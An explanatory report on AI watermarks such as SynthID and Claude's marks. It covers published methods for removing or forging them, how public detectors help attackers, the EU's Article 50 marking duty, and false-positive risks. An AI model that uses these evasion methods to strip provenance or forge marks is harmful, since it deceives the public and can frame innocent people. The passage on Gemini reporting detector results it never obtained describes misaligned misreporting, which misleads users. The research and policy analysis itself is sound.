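In April 2026, a developer known as Aloshdenny published an analysis of the invisible watermark in images from Google's AI models, along with code meant to defeat it. Like Gemini's text watermark, the image watermark is part of SynthID, but it changes pixels instead of using tournament sampling. According to Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?*, he identified some of the frequencies that carry the signal and tried to weaken them. Google spokesperson Myriam Khan told The Verge, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks."

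The two sides disagreed less than the coverage suggested. Aloshdenny admitted that he had only confused the detector until it stopped giving a definite answer, not erased the mark. Mediasat's *Разработчик обошел SynthID* (2026) still reported that his script removed the mark without noticeable loss of quality, but added that the script was unstable and did not always work on newer models. TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* stated that its writer had not tried the tool and could not vouch for it.

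The episode suggests that an outsider can learn part of the mark's structure by studying Gemini's pictures. It doesn't show how often the tool works, or that anyone could use it to put the mark on a real photograph. Confusing the detector may be as good as erasing the mark for someone who wants to pass off a fake as genuine, but the difference matters to Google because a better detector might still find a mark that is only damaged.

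### Two ways to mark a picture

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google's system works. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes to a finished picture, and the detector judges whether a picture contains such changes. Google trains the two together, so that the encoder learns to make changes that the detector can recognise. In simplified form, the training looks for an encoder $f$ and a detector $g$ that solve

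$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, f(x)) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $\tau$ is a random edit, such as cropping or compression. The loss $\ell$ is high when the detector misses a marked picture (+1) or flags an unmarked one (−1). The constant $\varepsilon$ limits the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked picture. A more visible mark would survive more edits, so the developer must balance durability against quality. The mark can also carry a hidden message, such as one showing which customer's model made the picture, but a longer message is harder to hide and recover.

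The encoder in effect makes adversarial examples, which explains the system's main weakness. An attacker can look for another small change that reverses the detector's answer.

Other schemes add the mark before the picture is generated. Tree-Ring, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023, hides a ring pattern in the frequencies of the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. To check a picture, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then searches it for the rings. The mark affects the composition of the whole picture, so an attacker has no unmarked original to compare it with.

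Google chose to mark finished pictures because one detector can then cover all its models, present and future. Detecting a mark in the starting noise instead requires running the diffusion model backwards, which is slow, and Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, for example on everything people share on social media. They add that marks in the starting noise can make a model's pictures less varied, and that this effect is very hard to test for.

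### What SynthID-Image can withstand

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edits. They set the false positive rate at 0.1%, averaged over the harshest edits. The table compares SynthID-O with WAM, a Meta system that had the best overall detection rate of the seven alternatives.

| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
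| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, maximum strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combinations of edits, maximum strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

People who looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures also noticed fewer extra flaws with SynthID-O than with any of the alternatives. The results are good, but they come from Google's own test and concern ordinary edits, not adaptive attacks.

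The paper's threat model also covers deliberate attackers, who may want to remove or forge the mark, alter the hidden message, extract a secret key or copy the networks. Some can only send queries, while others have the weights, or both the marked and unmarked versions of a picture, which makes their work much easier. Attackers can train a substitute detector and attack it, hoping the result also works against the real one. They can also have another generative model redraw the picture, which may remove the mark.

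Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. They aim to make attacks impractical at scale for people who can only send queries. They can keep improving the detector, so a later version may correctly classify a picture that today's version misclassifies. But they can't change the marks in pictures people have already published, so a weakness in the encoder remains in every picture it has marked.

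### The impossibility theorem

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked whether any watermark could resist every attacker with realistic computing power. They call a watermark strong if such an attacker can't remove it without making the content significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two things:

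1. A quality check, which tells the attacker how good a given answer to the prompt is.
2. A way to make small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time, and that can eventually lead from any good answer to any other.

Suppose a student has a watermarked essay. She uses a small model without a watermark to replace a random phrase, and keeps the change only if the essay is still at least as good as the original. She repeats this many times. This process is a random walk through the set of all good essays on the topic, and after enough steps, the essay she ends up with hardly depends on the one she started with.

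Nothing in this procedure uses the watermark's secret key, so the final essay is practically independent of it. The detector can flag such an essay only as often as it flags text that has nothing to do with the watermarked model, which is its false positive rate. If this rate is $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr[\text{detector finds no mark}] \approx 1 - \varepsilon$$

A provider could prevent this only with a detector that flags a large share of all good essays, but it would then wrongly accuse many people who wrote their own. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees about half this success rate, because it assumes the walk works only for answers of at least median quality. If the walk also works for worse answers, the guarantee approaches $1 - \varepsilon$.

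The attacker has to try roughly $t/p$ changes, where $t$ is the number of steps the walk needs and $p$ is the chance that a change preserves quality. If the walk needs 1,000 steps and one change in four preserves quality, that is about 4,000 changes. The attacker doesn't need to know which watermark the provider uses, and the small model can be much weaker than the one that wrote the essay.

### Where the assumptions may fail

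Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue that a quality check is usually available because judging an answer is no harder than writing one. In the worst case, the attacker can ask the watermarked model itself to grade the text. This argument is convincing for a school essay but less so for a legal opinion, where changing one word can introduce an error that a model overlooks. The quality check also has to include everything the attacker cares about, because the walk preserves quality but not meaning. A student may be happy with a different essay that gets the same grade, but someone spreading a false story about a particular politician needs the story to stay the same.

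The assumption about small changes fails when only one answer is right, as with the solution to a set of equations, but then there is no room for a watermark either. Poems and proofs are harder cases. Changing one rhyme in a sonnet spoils it until the matching line changes too, so single-word changes may never lead from one good sonnet to another. Larger changes could solve this, but they preserve quality less often.

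The theorem also doesn't specify how many steps a walk needs, and for some content the number might be impractically large. So it rules out a watermark that resists every attacker under these conditions, but it doesn't show that every watermark can be removed with little computation. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expect the conditions to become easier to meet as models improve. This seems right for pictures in particular, since few models could judge a picture from a simple request in 2023 and many now can.

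They think even weak watermarks can help developers keep AI-generated content out of training data, trace exact copies, and make cheating or misinformation more expensive or inconvenient. A hoax from the summer of 2026 supports this. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, which spread widely before fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it. The mark had survived screenshots and reposting on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Whoever made the picture either hadn't tried to remove the mark or had failed to.

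### Measured removal and the loss of quality

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues also carried out their attack. For text, they had Llama 2 7B continue news articles for 200 tokens with three watermarks. For pictures, they redrew small random squares until 100 changes had passed the quality check. The table gives average p-values, the chance that unmarked content would look at least as strongly marked. GPT-4 then compared the versions before and after the attack, on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to +1 (strongly prefers the altered version).

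| Watermark | p-value before | p-value after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists (text) | 0.002 | 0.187 | −0.09 |
| Unigram (text) | 0.00000000005 | 0.208 | −0.08 |
| EXP (text) | Below 0.0002 | 0.312 | −0.07 |
| Stable Signature (pictures) | 0.000006 | 0.059 | −0.09 |
| Invisible Watermark (pictures) | 0.00002 | 0.206 | −0.14 |

On average, even a lenient test with a 5% false positive rate could no longer detect the marks, and the loss of quality was small. These averages don't show what share of the marks disappeared, and the quality scores for text cover only successful attacks. As a check, the researchers had the small model write 40 continuations by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time, so the attack did not work merely because the small model could write equally well.

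Faster attacks are less general or target a particular kind of watermark. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), Diaa, Aremu and Lukas trained small models to rephrase text so that it would evade a chosen watermark. The models evaded every watermark in the study, including ones they had not seen in training, and each took less than seven GPU hours to train. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang proved that the plain average score for Gemini's text watermark is vulnerable when the number of tournament rounds increases. They used this to break the scheme without access to its internals. Google's trained detector doesn't rely on the plain average, so the proof may not apply to it.

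For pictures, a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference set an early benchmark by having teams try to remove invisible marks. Teams knew which method the provider had used in only one of the two tracks. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the marks with negligible damage to the pictures. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner attacked seven schemes, including some that alter a picture's structure and had been harder for earlier attacks to remove. Their attack didn't use any detector's output, and it reduced detection of even the most resistant scheme to 43%.

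These results come mostly from published research systems, which attackers can study at leisure, so the rates do not apply directly to SynthID. They do show that a provider can infer little about resistance to deliberate removal from the high detection rates after cropping and compression.

### Forging a mark

A forged watermark creates false evidence of where content came from. A politician filmed taking a bribe could have a watermark added to the video and then claim the footage was AI-generated. Someone could also add a company's watermark to a racist text that its model would have refused to write, so that the company gets the blame. Such forgeries do more damage the more people trust the detector.

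Some forgeries need no technical skill. If a watermark survives light editing, a user can ask a chatbot for a harmless article and insert one defamatory sentence, and the article will still carry the chatbot's watermark. Someone with a real photograph may be able to get it watermarked by having an AI tool make a trivial change. Detecting a watermark therefore cannot show how much of the content a model produced.

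Other forgeries require the attacker to learn the mark. Jovanović and colleagues did this for text in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). Without obtaining the secret key, they sent many prompts to a watermarked model and compared its answers with ordinary text to estimate which tokens the mark favoured in which contexts. An attacker can then choose those tokens to forge the mark or avoid them to remove it. For less than $50, they could do both, with an average success rate above 80%. The watermarks they attacked used variants of green lists, so the figures don't apply directly to SynthID-Text.

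Image watermarks can also be forged, a problem that *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls identity leakage. The paper considers a marking service that hides a secret message in each user's pictures to identify that user. The difference between a marked picture and its original contains much of this message. An attacker can estimate the difference from a single marked picture and transfer it to an unrelated one, which may then pass as the user's own. This often leaves visible flaws, but the result is cleaner if the attacker has several pictures from the same user.

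Training a watermark to survive attacks makes it even easier to forge, because a detector trained to read a badly damaged mark can also read the faint copy in a forgery. A provider that measures only how well its marks survive could make them easier to forge without noticing. Giving every picture a different message doesn't solve the problem, according to Zhang, Dong and colleagues, and it requires the provider to store the originals.

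Their remedy, W-IR, trains the encoder so that the difference between the marked picture and the original reveals as little as possible about the message. They report that it greatly reduces forgery without making the mark easier to remove. It could protect only pictures that a provider marks after adopting it. Gowal and colleagues describe a related precaution in SynthID-Image, which ties each mark to the content of its picture so that the mark is less likely to work on another picture. Aloshdenny claims to have found recurring patterns, so Google may not have fully achieved this, but he did not show that he could transfer a mark.

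### Why a public detector also helps attackers

A watermark is of little use to the public if nobody outside the company can check it. Google first gave its *SynthID Detector* to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers, and later let anyone check pictures in the Gemini app. Richardson and Kohli (2026) report in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that by May 2026, people had used that feature 50 million times and Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its pictures that month and opened its own checking page. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Google fully released its detector to the public on 7 October, with coverage of content from more companies.

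In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content, as Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. Identifying this content therefore depends more on the invisible watermark.

Public access to detectors helps outsiders find mistakes. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although those who had posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. A forged watermark could explain these results, but so could an ordinary false positive or an edit that the politicians didn't know about. The politicians had to defend pictures that were apparently real, and a forger could put other people in the same position.

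Some errors come from asking a chatbot to run the detector. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about the same picture. Gemini first answered that SynthID had detected AI editing, then, without running the detector, that the picture was an authentic photograph, and finally that Google's AI had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes similar contradictions about a video. A chatbot can misreport the result of a sound test, so a page that shows the detector's output directly is safer.

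Even a detector without such faults makes many errors when it checks millions of pictures. At the 0.1% false positive rate in Google's tests, it would wrongly flag 50,000 out of 50 million unmarked pictures.

A detector's answers also help an attacker. Someone who can test a picture, change it slightly and test it again can search for a version that the detector misses, or for a version of a real photograph that it flags. The automated attack on Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers worked in a similar way. If the detector is private, an attacker can still redraw a picture or rephrase a text to remove the mark, but can't check whether it is gone.

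### Keys, limited access and several marks

A secret key makes forgery harder, since an outsider doesn't know what pattern to create. It doesn't prevent removal, because the random walk never uses the key, and Jovanović and colleagues could estimate a pattern without it. A provider can use several keys so that no single pattern recurs often enough to learn, but the detector must then test each key, which raises the overall false positive rate. With ten keys and a rate of 0.1% for each, almost 1% of unmarked texts would match at least one. Lowering the rate for each key to 0.01% brings the total back to about 0.1%, but the detector will then miss more marked texts, especially short ones.

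Cryptographic signatures could let anyone check a watermark that only the provider can create. Gowal and colleagues see this as a goal for future work, because a signature needs a longer hidden message. A signature would not stop people from damaging the watermark.

Limiting access to the detector is the most practical compromise so far. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a service with strict rate limits that checks pictures and sound for any developer, but text only for approved organisations. It reports only whether it found a watermark, without a score, so an attacker can't see whether an edit brought a picture closer to changing the result. OpenAI also forbids repeated queries aimed at evading a watermark, but this deters only people who follow the rules. Rate limits should stop most individuals, but not an organisation with thousands of accounts, such as the ones behind the distillation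 campaigns. Publishing the detector's weights would remove this protection.

A provider can also combine watermarks, but the benefit depends on how many it must detect to treat content as watermarked. Suppose an attacker can remove each of two watermarks 80% of the time and forge each one 20% of the time, and success with one doesn't affect success with the other.

| Evidence required | Removal succeeds | Forgery succeeds |
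|---|---|---|
| A single mark | 80% | 20% |
| Either of two marks | 64% | 36% |
| Both marks | 96% | 4% |

Accepting either mark makes removal harder and forgery easier, and requiring both has the opposite effect. In practice, the gain against removal is probably smaller than in the table, because redrawing a picture can damage both marks at once. A platform that wants to label AI pictures can accept either mark, because a wrong label does limited harm and the platform can correct it. A court or a university should require stronger evidence before it blames anyone.

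For such cases, Gowal and colleagues suggest a second check that does not rely on a watermark. The provider stores an embedding of every picture its models generate and looks for a match when someone submits a marked picture. A real photograph with a forged mark would fail this check because the provider has no record of generating it. But storing the embeddings is expensive, and false matches become more common as the collection grows, so the provider may have to delete older records. It could then no longer use this check to verify the marks on those pictures.

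## The European duty to mark AI output

Google chose to watermark Gemini's text, but since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI in the European Union to mark what their systems produce. The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use those systems professionally.

### What Article 50 requires

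Providers must ensure that the sound, pictures, video and text from their systems are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) quote this wording in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a guide to complying with the law. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take the cost into account. The marks don't have to be visible to people.

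Deployers, by contrast, must tell people directly, so a provider's hidden mark is not enough. They must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The disclosure must come no later than when somebody first sees or hears the content.

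The exceptions are broad. Providers don't have to mark output when a system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, this covers grammar correction, spellchecking and translation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*. The Commission also excludes source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters. Deployers don't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility, so a newspaper can publish AI-written articles without a label once an editor has checked them. For satire and art, a deployer may disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

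In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act. Systems on the market before 2 August had to start marking their output by 2 December. Nobody has to mark content that was already public before 2 August. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

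### The Code of Practice

Article 50 leaves the technical details open. Six independent experts supplied them in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Companies can choose whether to sign it. The table shows the marks that providers must normally use if they sign.

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, sound and video | Yes | Yes |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Yes | Yes, from 200 tokens |
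| Plain text of 200 tokens or more | Not possible | Yes |
| Plain text under 200 tokens | Not possible | No |

Most content needs both because the experts think no single technique yet meets all four of the law's requirements. A provider may use another method, or only one, if it can prove to the authorities that this approach works at least as well. It may also keep a log of its output to compare texts against, but a log alone is not enough.

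Bontcheva and colleagues consider 200 tokens enough for a basic level of reliability. That is optimistic, since Google's public software missed most watermarked passages of that length in tests by Nemecek and colleagues.

Signatories must offer a free detector. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests, if the detector is expensive to run. Authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access. The provider must delete submitted content straight after the test. The result must show, where feasible, whether it rests on metadata or a watermark. For plain text, a provider may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts until more reliable methods exist, because the results could mislead non-experts.

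**Robustness.** Together, the marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. For text, they should also survive replacement with synonyms, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Providers must also test their marks against deliberate removal and copying. Today's text watermarks fall well short of these requirements, since rephrasing removes them. But the duty again extends only as far as is technically feasible, and the Code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their own systems by their own standards. A provider could therefore comply with a text watermark that is lost when the text is reworded, as long as no better one exists.

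The experts also encourage limiting the number of requests to a detector, so that attackers can't use it to perfect a forgery. Such limits are hard to reconcile with unlimited access for thousands of schools and newsrooms, any of which could lose control of an account.

**Interoperability.** By 2 February 2027, signatories must make it easier to check content without knowing which company's model produced it. They can adopt a common way of sending queries to the right detector, run a joint detector, or put a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

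The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the providers' part and 192 for the deployers' part, with some organisations in both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has not signed, nor have DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models.

Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the law, though it doesn't prove compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have approved the Code as adequate, so signatories can point to its measures anywhere in the EU. Companies that don't sign must justify their own methods to the national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, they may have to compare these methods with the Code's and answer more requests for information.

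### How signed metadata works

The Code doesn't name a technology for signed metadata, but IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA meets its criteria. C2PA is an open standard for provenance metadata from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies usually call the records "Content Credentials". An image generator creates one as follows:

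1. It writes down how the picture came about, for example that an AI model generated it, with the name of the tool and the time.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single pixel, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate that shows whose key it is.

Anyone can check the result without knowing a secret. The checking software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. The two differ if somebody has retouched the picture without updating the record. The software also uses the public key in the certificate to verify the signature, and checks whether a recognised authority issued the certificate. Editing software that supports C2PA adds a new signed record and keeps the old one, so the file contains a history of its edits.

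The signature proves who made the record, but the record can still be false. Some cameras now sign their photographs, so a forger could use one to photograph an AI picture on a screen and get a file with a valid credential from a real camera.

The credential is also easy to lose because it is attached to the file and is not part of the image itself. A screenshot copies only the pixels into a new file, without the credential. Many programs and websites drop the credential when they convert or compress a file, and plain text has nowhere to store one.

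Suppose an editor receives a picture of a flood. If it has a valid credential from an image generator, she learns which company's system made it and when. A chance match is practically impossible, and a forger would need the company's private key. A watermark gives only statistical evidence, usually with less detail. But a screenshot of the picture loses the credential and may keep the watermark, as happened with the fake picture of Senator McConnell. A credential can also expose a forged watermark. If somebody adds an AI company's watermark to a real photograph, the photographer can produce the original with the camera's signature.

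### The first four months

Anthropic announced on 10 August that it would mark Claude's output worldwide. The text watermark is present even when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images, also carry a C2PA credential, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

By 3 December, the day after the deadline for older systems, Anthropic listed text watermarks for all 19 models on the page. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. A likely reason is that a low temperature makes text more predictable.

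Tools for removing the mark appeared within days. In *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the most popular one, by the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer. He wrote the first version in about five hours, and by 19 August the program had more than 14,000 stars on the software site GitHub, a rough measure of developers' interest. Meyer supports attribution but complains that the watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing". His program comes with no guarantee, and The Indian Express notes that while Anthropic's detector was unavailable, nobody could be certain the program worked. Signatories of the Code promise not to offer such tools, but the promise doesn't bind anyone else.

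Google signed the Code on 24 July but warned that further rules could harm Europe's competitiveness. In August it decided to let users remove the visible mark from AI pictures. This fits the law because a provider's mark only has to be machine-readable and, as Bonk reports, the invisible SynthID mark remains. A deployer who publishes a deepfake picture still has to add a visible label.

OpenAI was slower to mark text. Search Engine Journal found in mid-August that the company listed marks for pictures and sound but none for text, and that neither Meta nor Microsoft had published a specific policy on marking text. OpenAI's detection service now also lets approved organisations check text, which suggests that the company has since begun to mark at least some text.

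Access to Anthropic's text detector is similarly limited. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can selected companies that have to check their own output. A university can therefore run a test that an accused student cannot repeat. Anyone can use a free online checker to look for a Claude credential in a file, but most people could not test a text for Claude's watermark on 20 November, when Stellman (2026) published *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

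### China, California and South Korea

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and are stricter in several ways. Providers must put a record in the file's metadata and add a noticeable label to any content, including text, that could mislead the public. Online platforms must check uploads for this record and label them accordingly. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so, so a program like Meyer's could be illegal there.

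California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and sound but not text. Lawmakers postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the same day Article 50 starts to apply. A provider with more than a million monthly users must include a hidden mark, give users the option of a visible one and offer a free public detector. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

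South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users that content comes from generative AI and must label realistic fakes clearly. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Arguments for and against the duty

The main argument for the European duty is that people should be able to find out where content comes from. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), Vice-President Henna Virkkunen argues that Europeans "have a right to know" when AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read, especially if that content can shape public debate.

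Making marking compulsory for every provider also removes much of the disadvantage of doing it. A company that marks its output when its competitors don't risks losing customers to them. Some subscribers cancelled Claude over the watermark, and OpenAI had earlier built a text watermark but not released it.

The European duty to mark AI output can't ensure that all output is marked, because people who run open-weight models can omit the marks. With methods such as SynthID-Text, the watermark comes from the program that picks the tokens, not from the weights, so anyone who downloads a model can use a different program. The Code encourages developers to build watermarks into their models but doesn't oblige them to. For open-source models, it is enough to advise users in the documentation not to tamper with metadata.

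The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models in its comments on the second draft. The duty does have a gap for these models, but stricter wording would not close it, because developers cannot control what people do with a copy of the weights. The duty will work mainly when people use commercial services and don't bother to remove the marks.

WITNESS also wanted explicit privacy rules for signed metadata, because it is disputed which details count as personal data. The final Code partly addresses this by advising signatories to leave sensitive information out of any further details they add to the metadata.

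In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) argues that people could keep rewording a text until a public detector no longer finds the mark, and that interoperability would force companies to reveal methods that only work while they are secret. The Code largely avoids the secrecy problem, because a company can answer other people's queries without revealing its key. It reduces the rewording problem by letting companies restrict text detectors to experts, but then the public can't check text at all, even though its right to know is the reason for the law.

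Many writers object that the watermark will flag their own work. The lawyer Peter Harrell called it "ridiculous" that Claude would mark text he wrote himself and uploaded for copy-editing, according to Complex's *Claude Could Put an Invisible AI Watermark on Writing You Wrote Yourself*. The political scientist Maya Sen dictates much of her writing and has AI clean up the transcript, and people with dyslexia work similarly.

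The EU doesn't require marks in these cases if the changes amount to standard editing. Anthropic adds them anyway because it watermarks at the level of the model, whatever the task. It also marks translations, which the Commission's guidelines exempt, so detecting a mark doesn't show that the law required one.

### What a detector result can prove

Even a very accurate detector will accuse many innocent people if enough institutions use it. Suppose schools test a million texts that people wrote without any AI, and the false positive rate is 0.1%:

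$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

The detector wrongly flags 1,000 texts. How far a school should trust a positive result depends on how many marked texts are among the texts it tests. If there are 10,000 and the detector finds half of them, it flags 6,000 texts in total, of which about 17% are false alarms. If there are only 1,000 and it again finds half, it flags 1,500 texts, of which two thirds are false alarms.

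Repeated tests make this worse for individuals. A student who hands in 40 essays during a degree, all written without AI, has this chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent:

$$1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 3.9\%$$

These figures include only chance errors. They exclude cases where a student wrote the work, Claude translated it, and the detector correctly found the watermark. Anthropic describes a detected mark as a signal that Claude processed the content, not as conclusive evidence of its origin.

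A school or employer should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to ask questions, for instance about earlier drafts, and not as grounds for punishment. The Code offers a small safeguard by requiring signatories to supply, on request, a signed copy of the result with the time of the test and a hash of the text. An accused person can use this copy to check that the institution tested the right version, if the institution shares it.

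A negative result is even easier to misuse. Search Engine Journal expects clients, universities and online marketplaces to start asking for proof that a person wrote a text. A watermark detector can't provide this, because a negative result can also mean that somebody paraphrased AI output or generated the text with an unmarked open-weight model.
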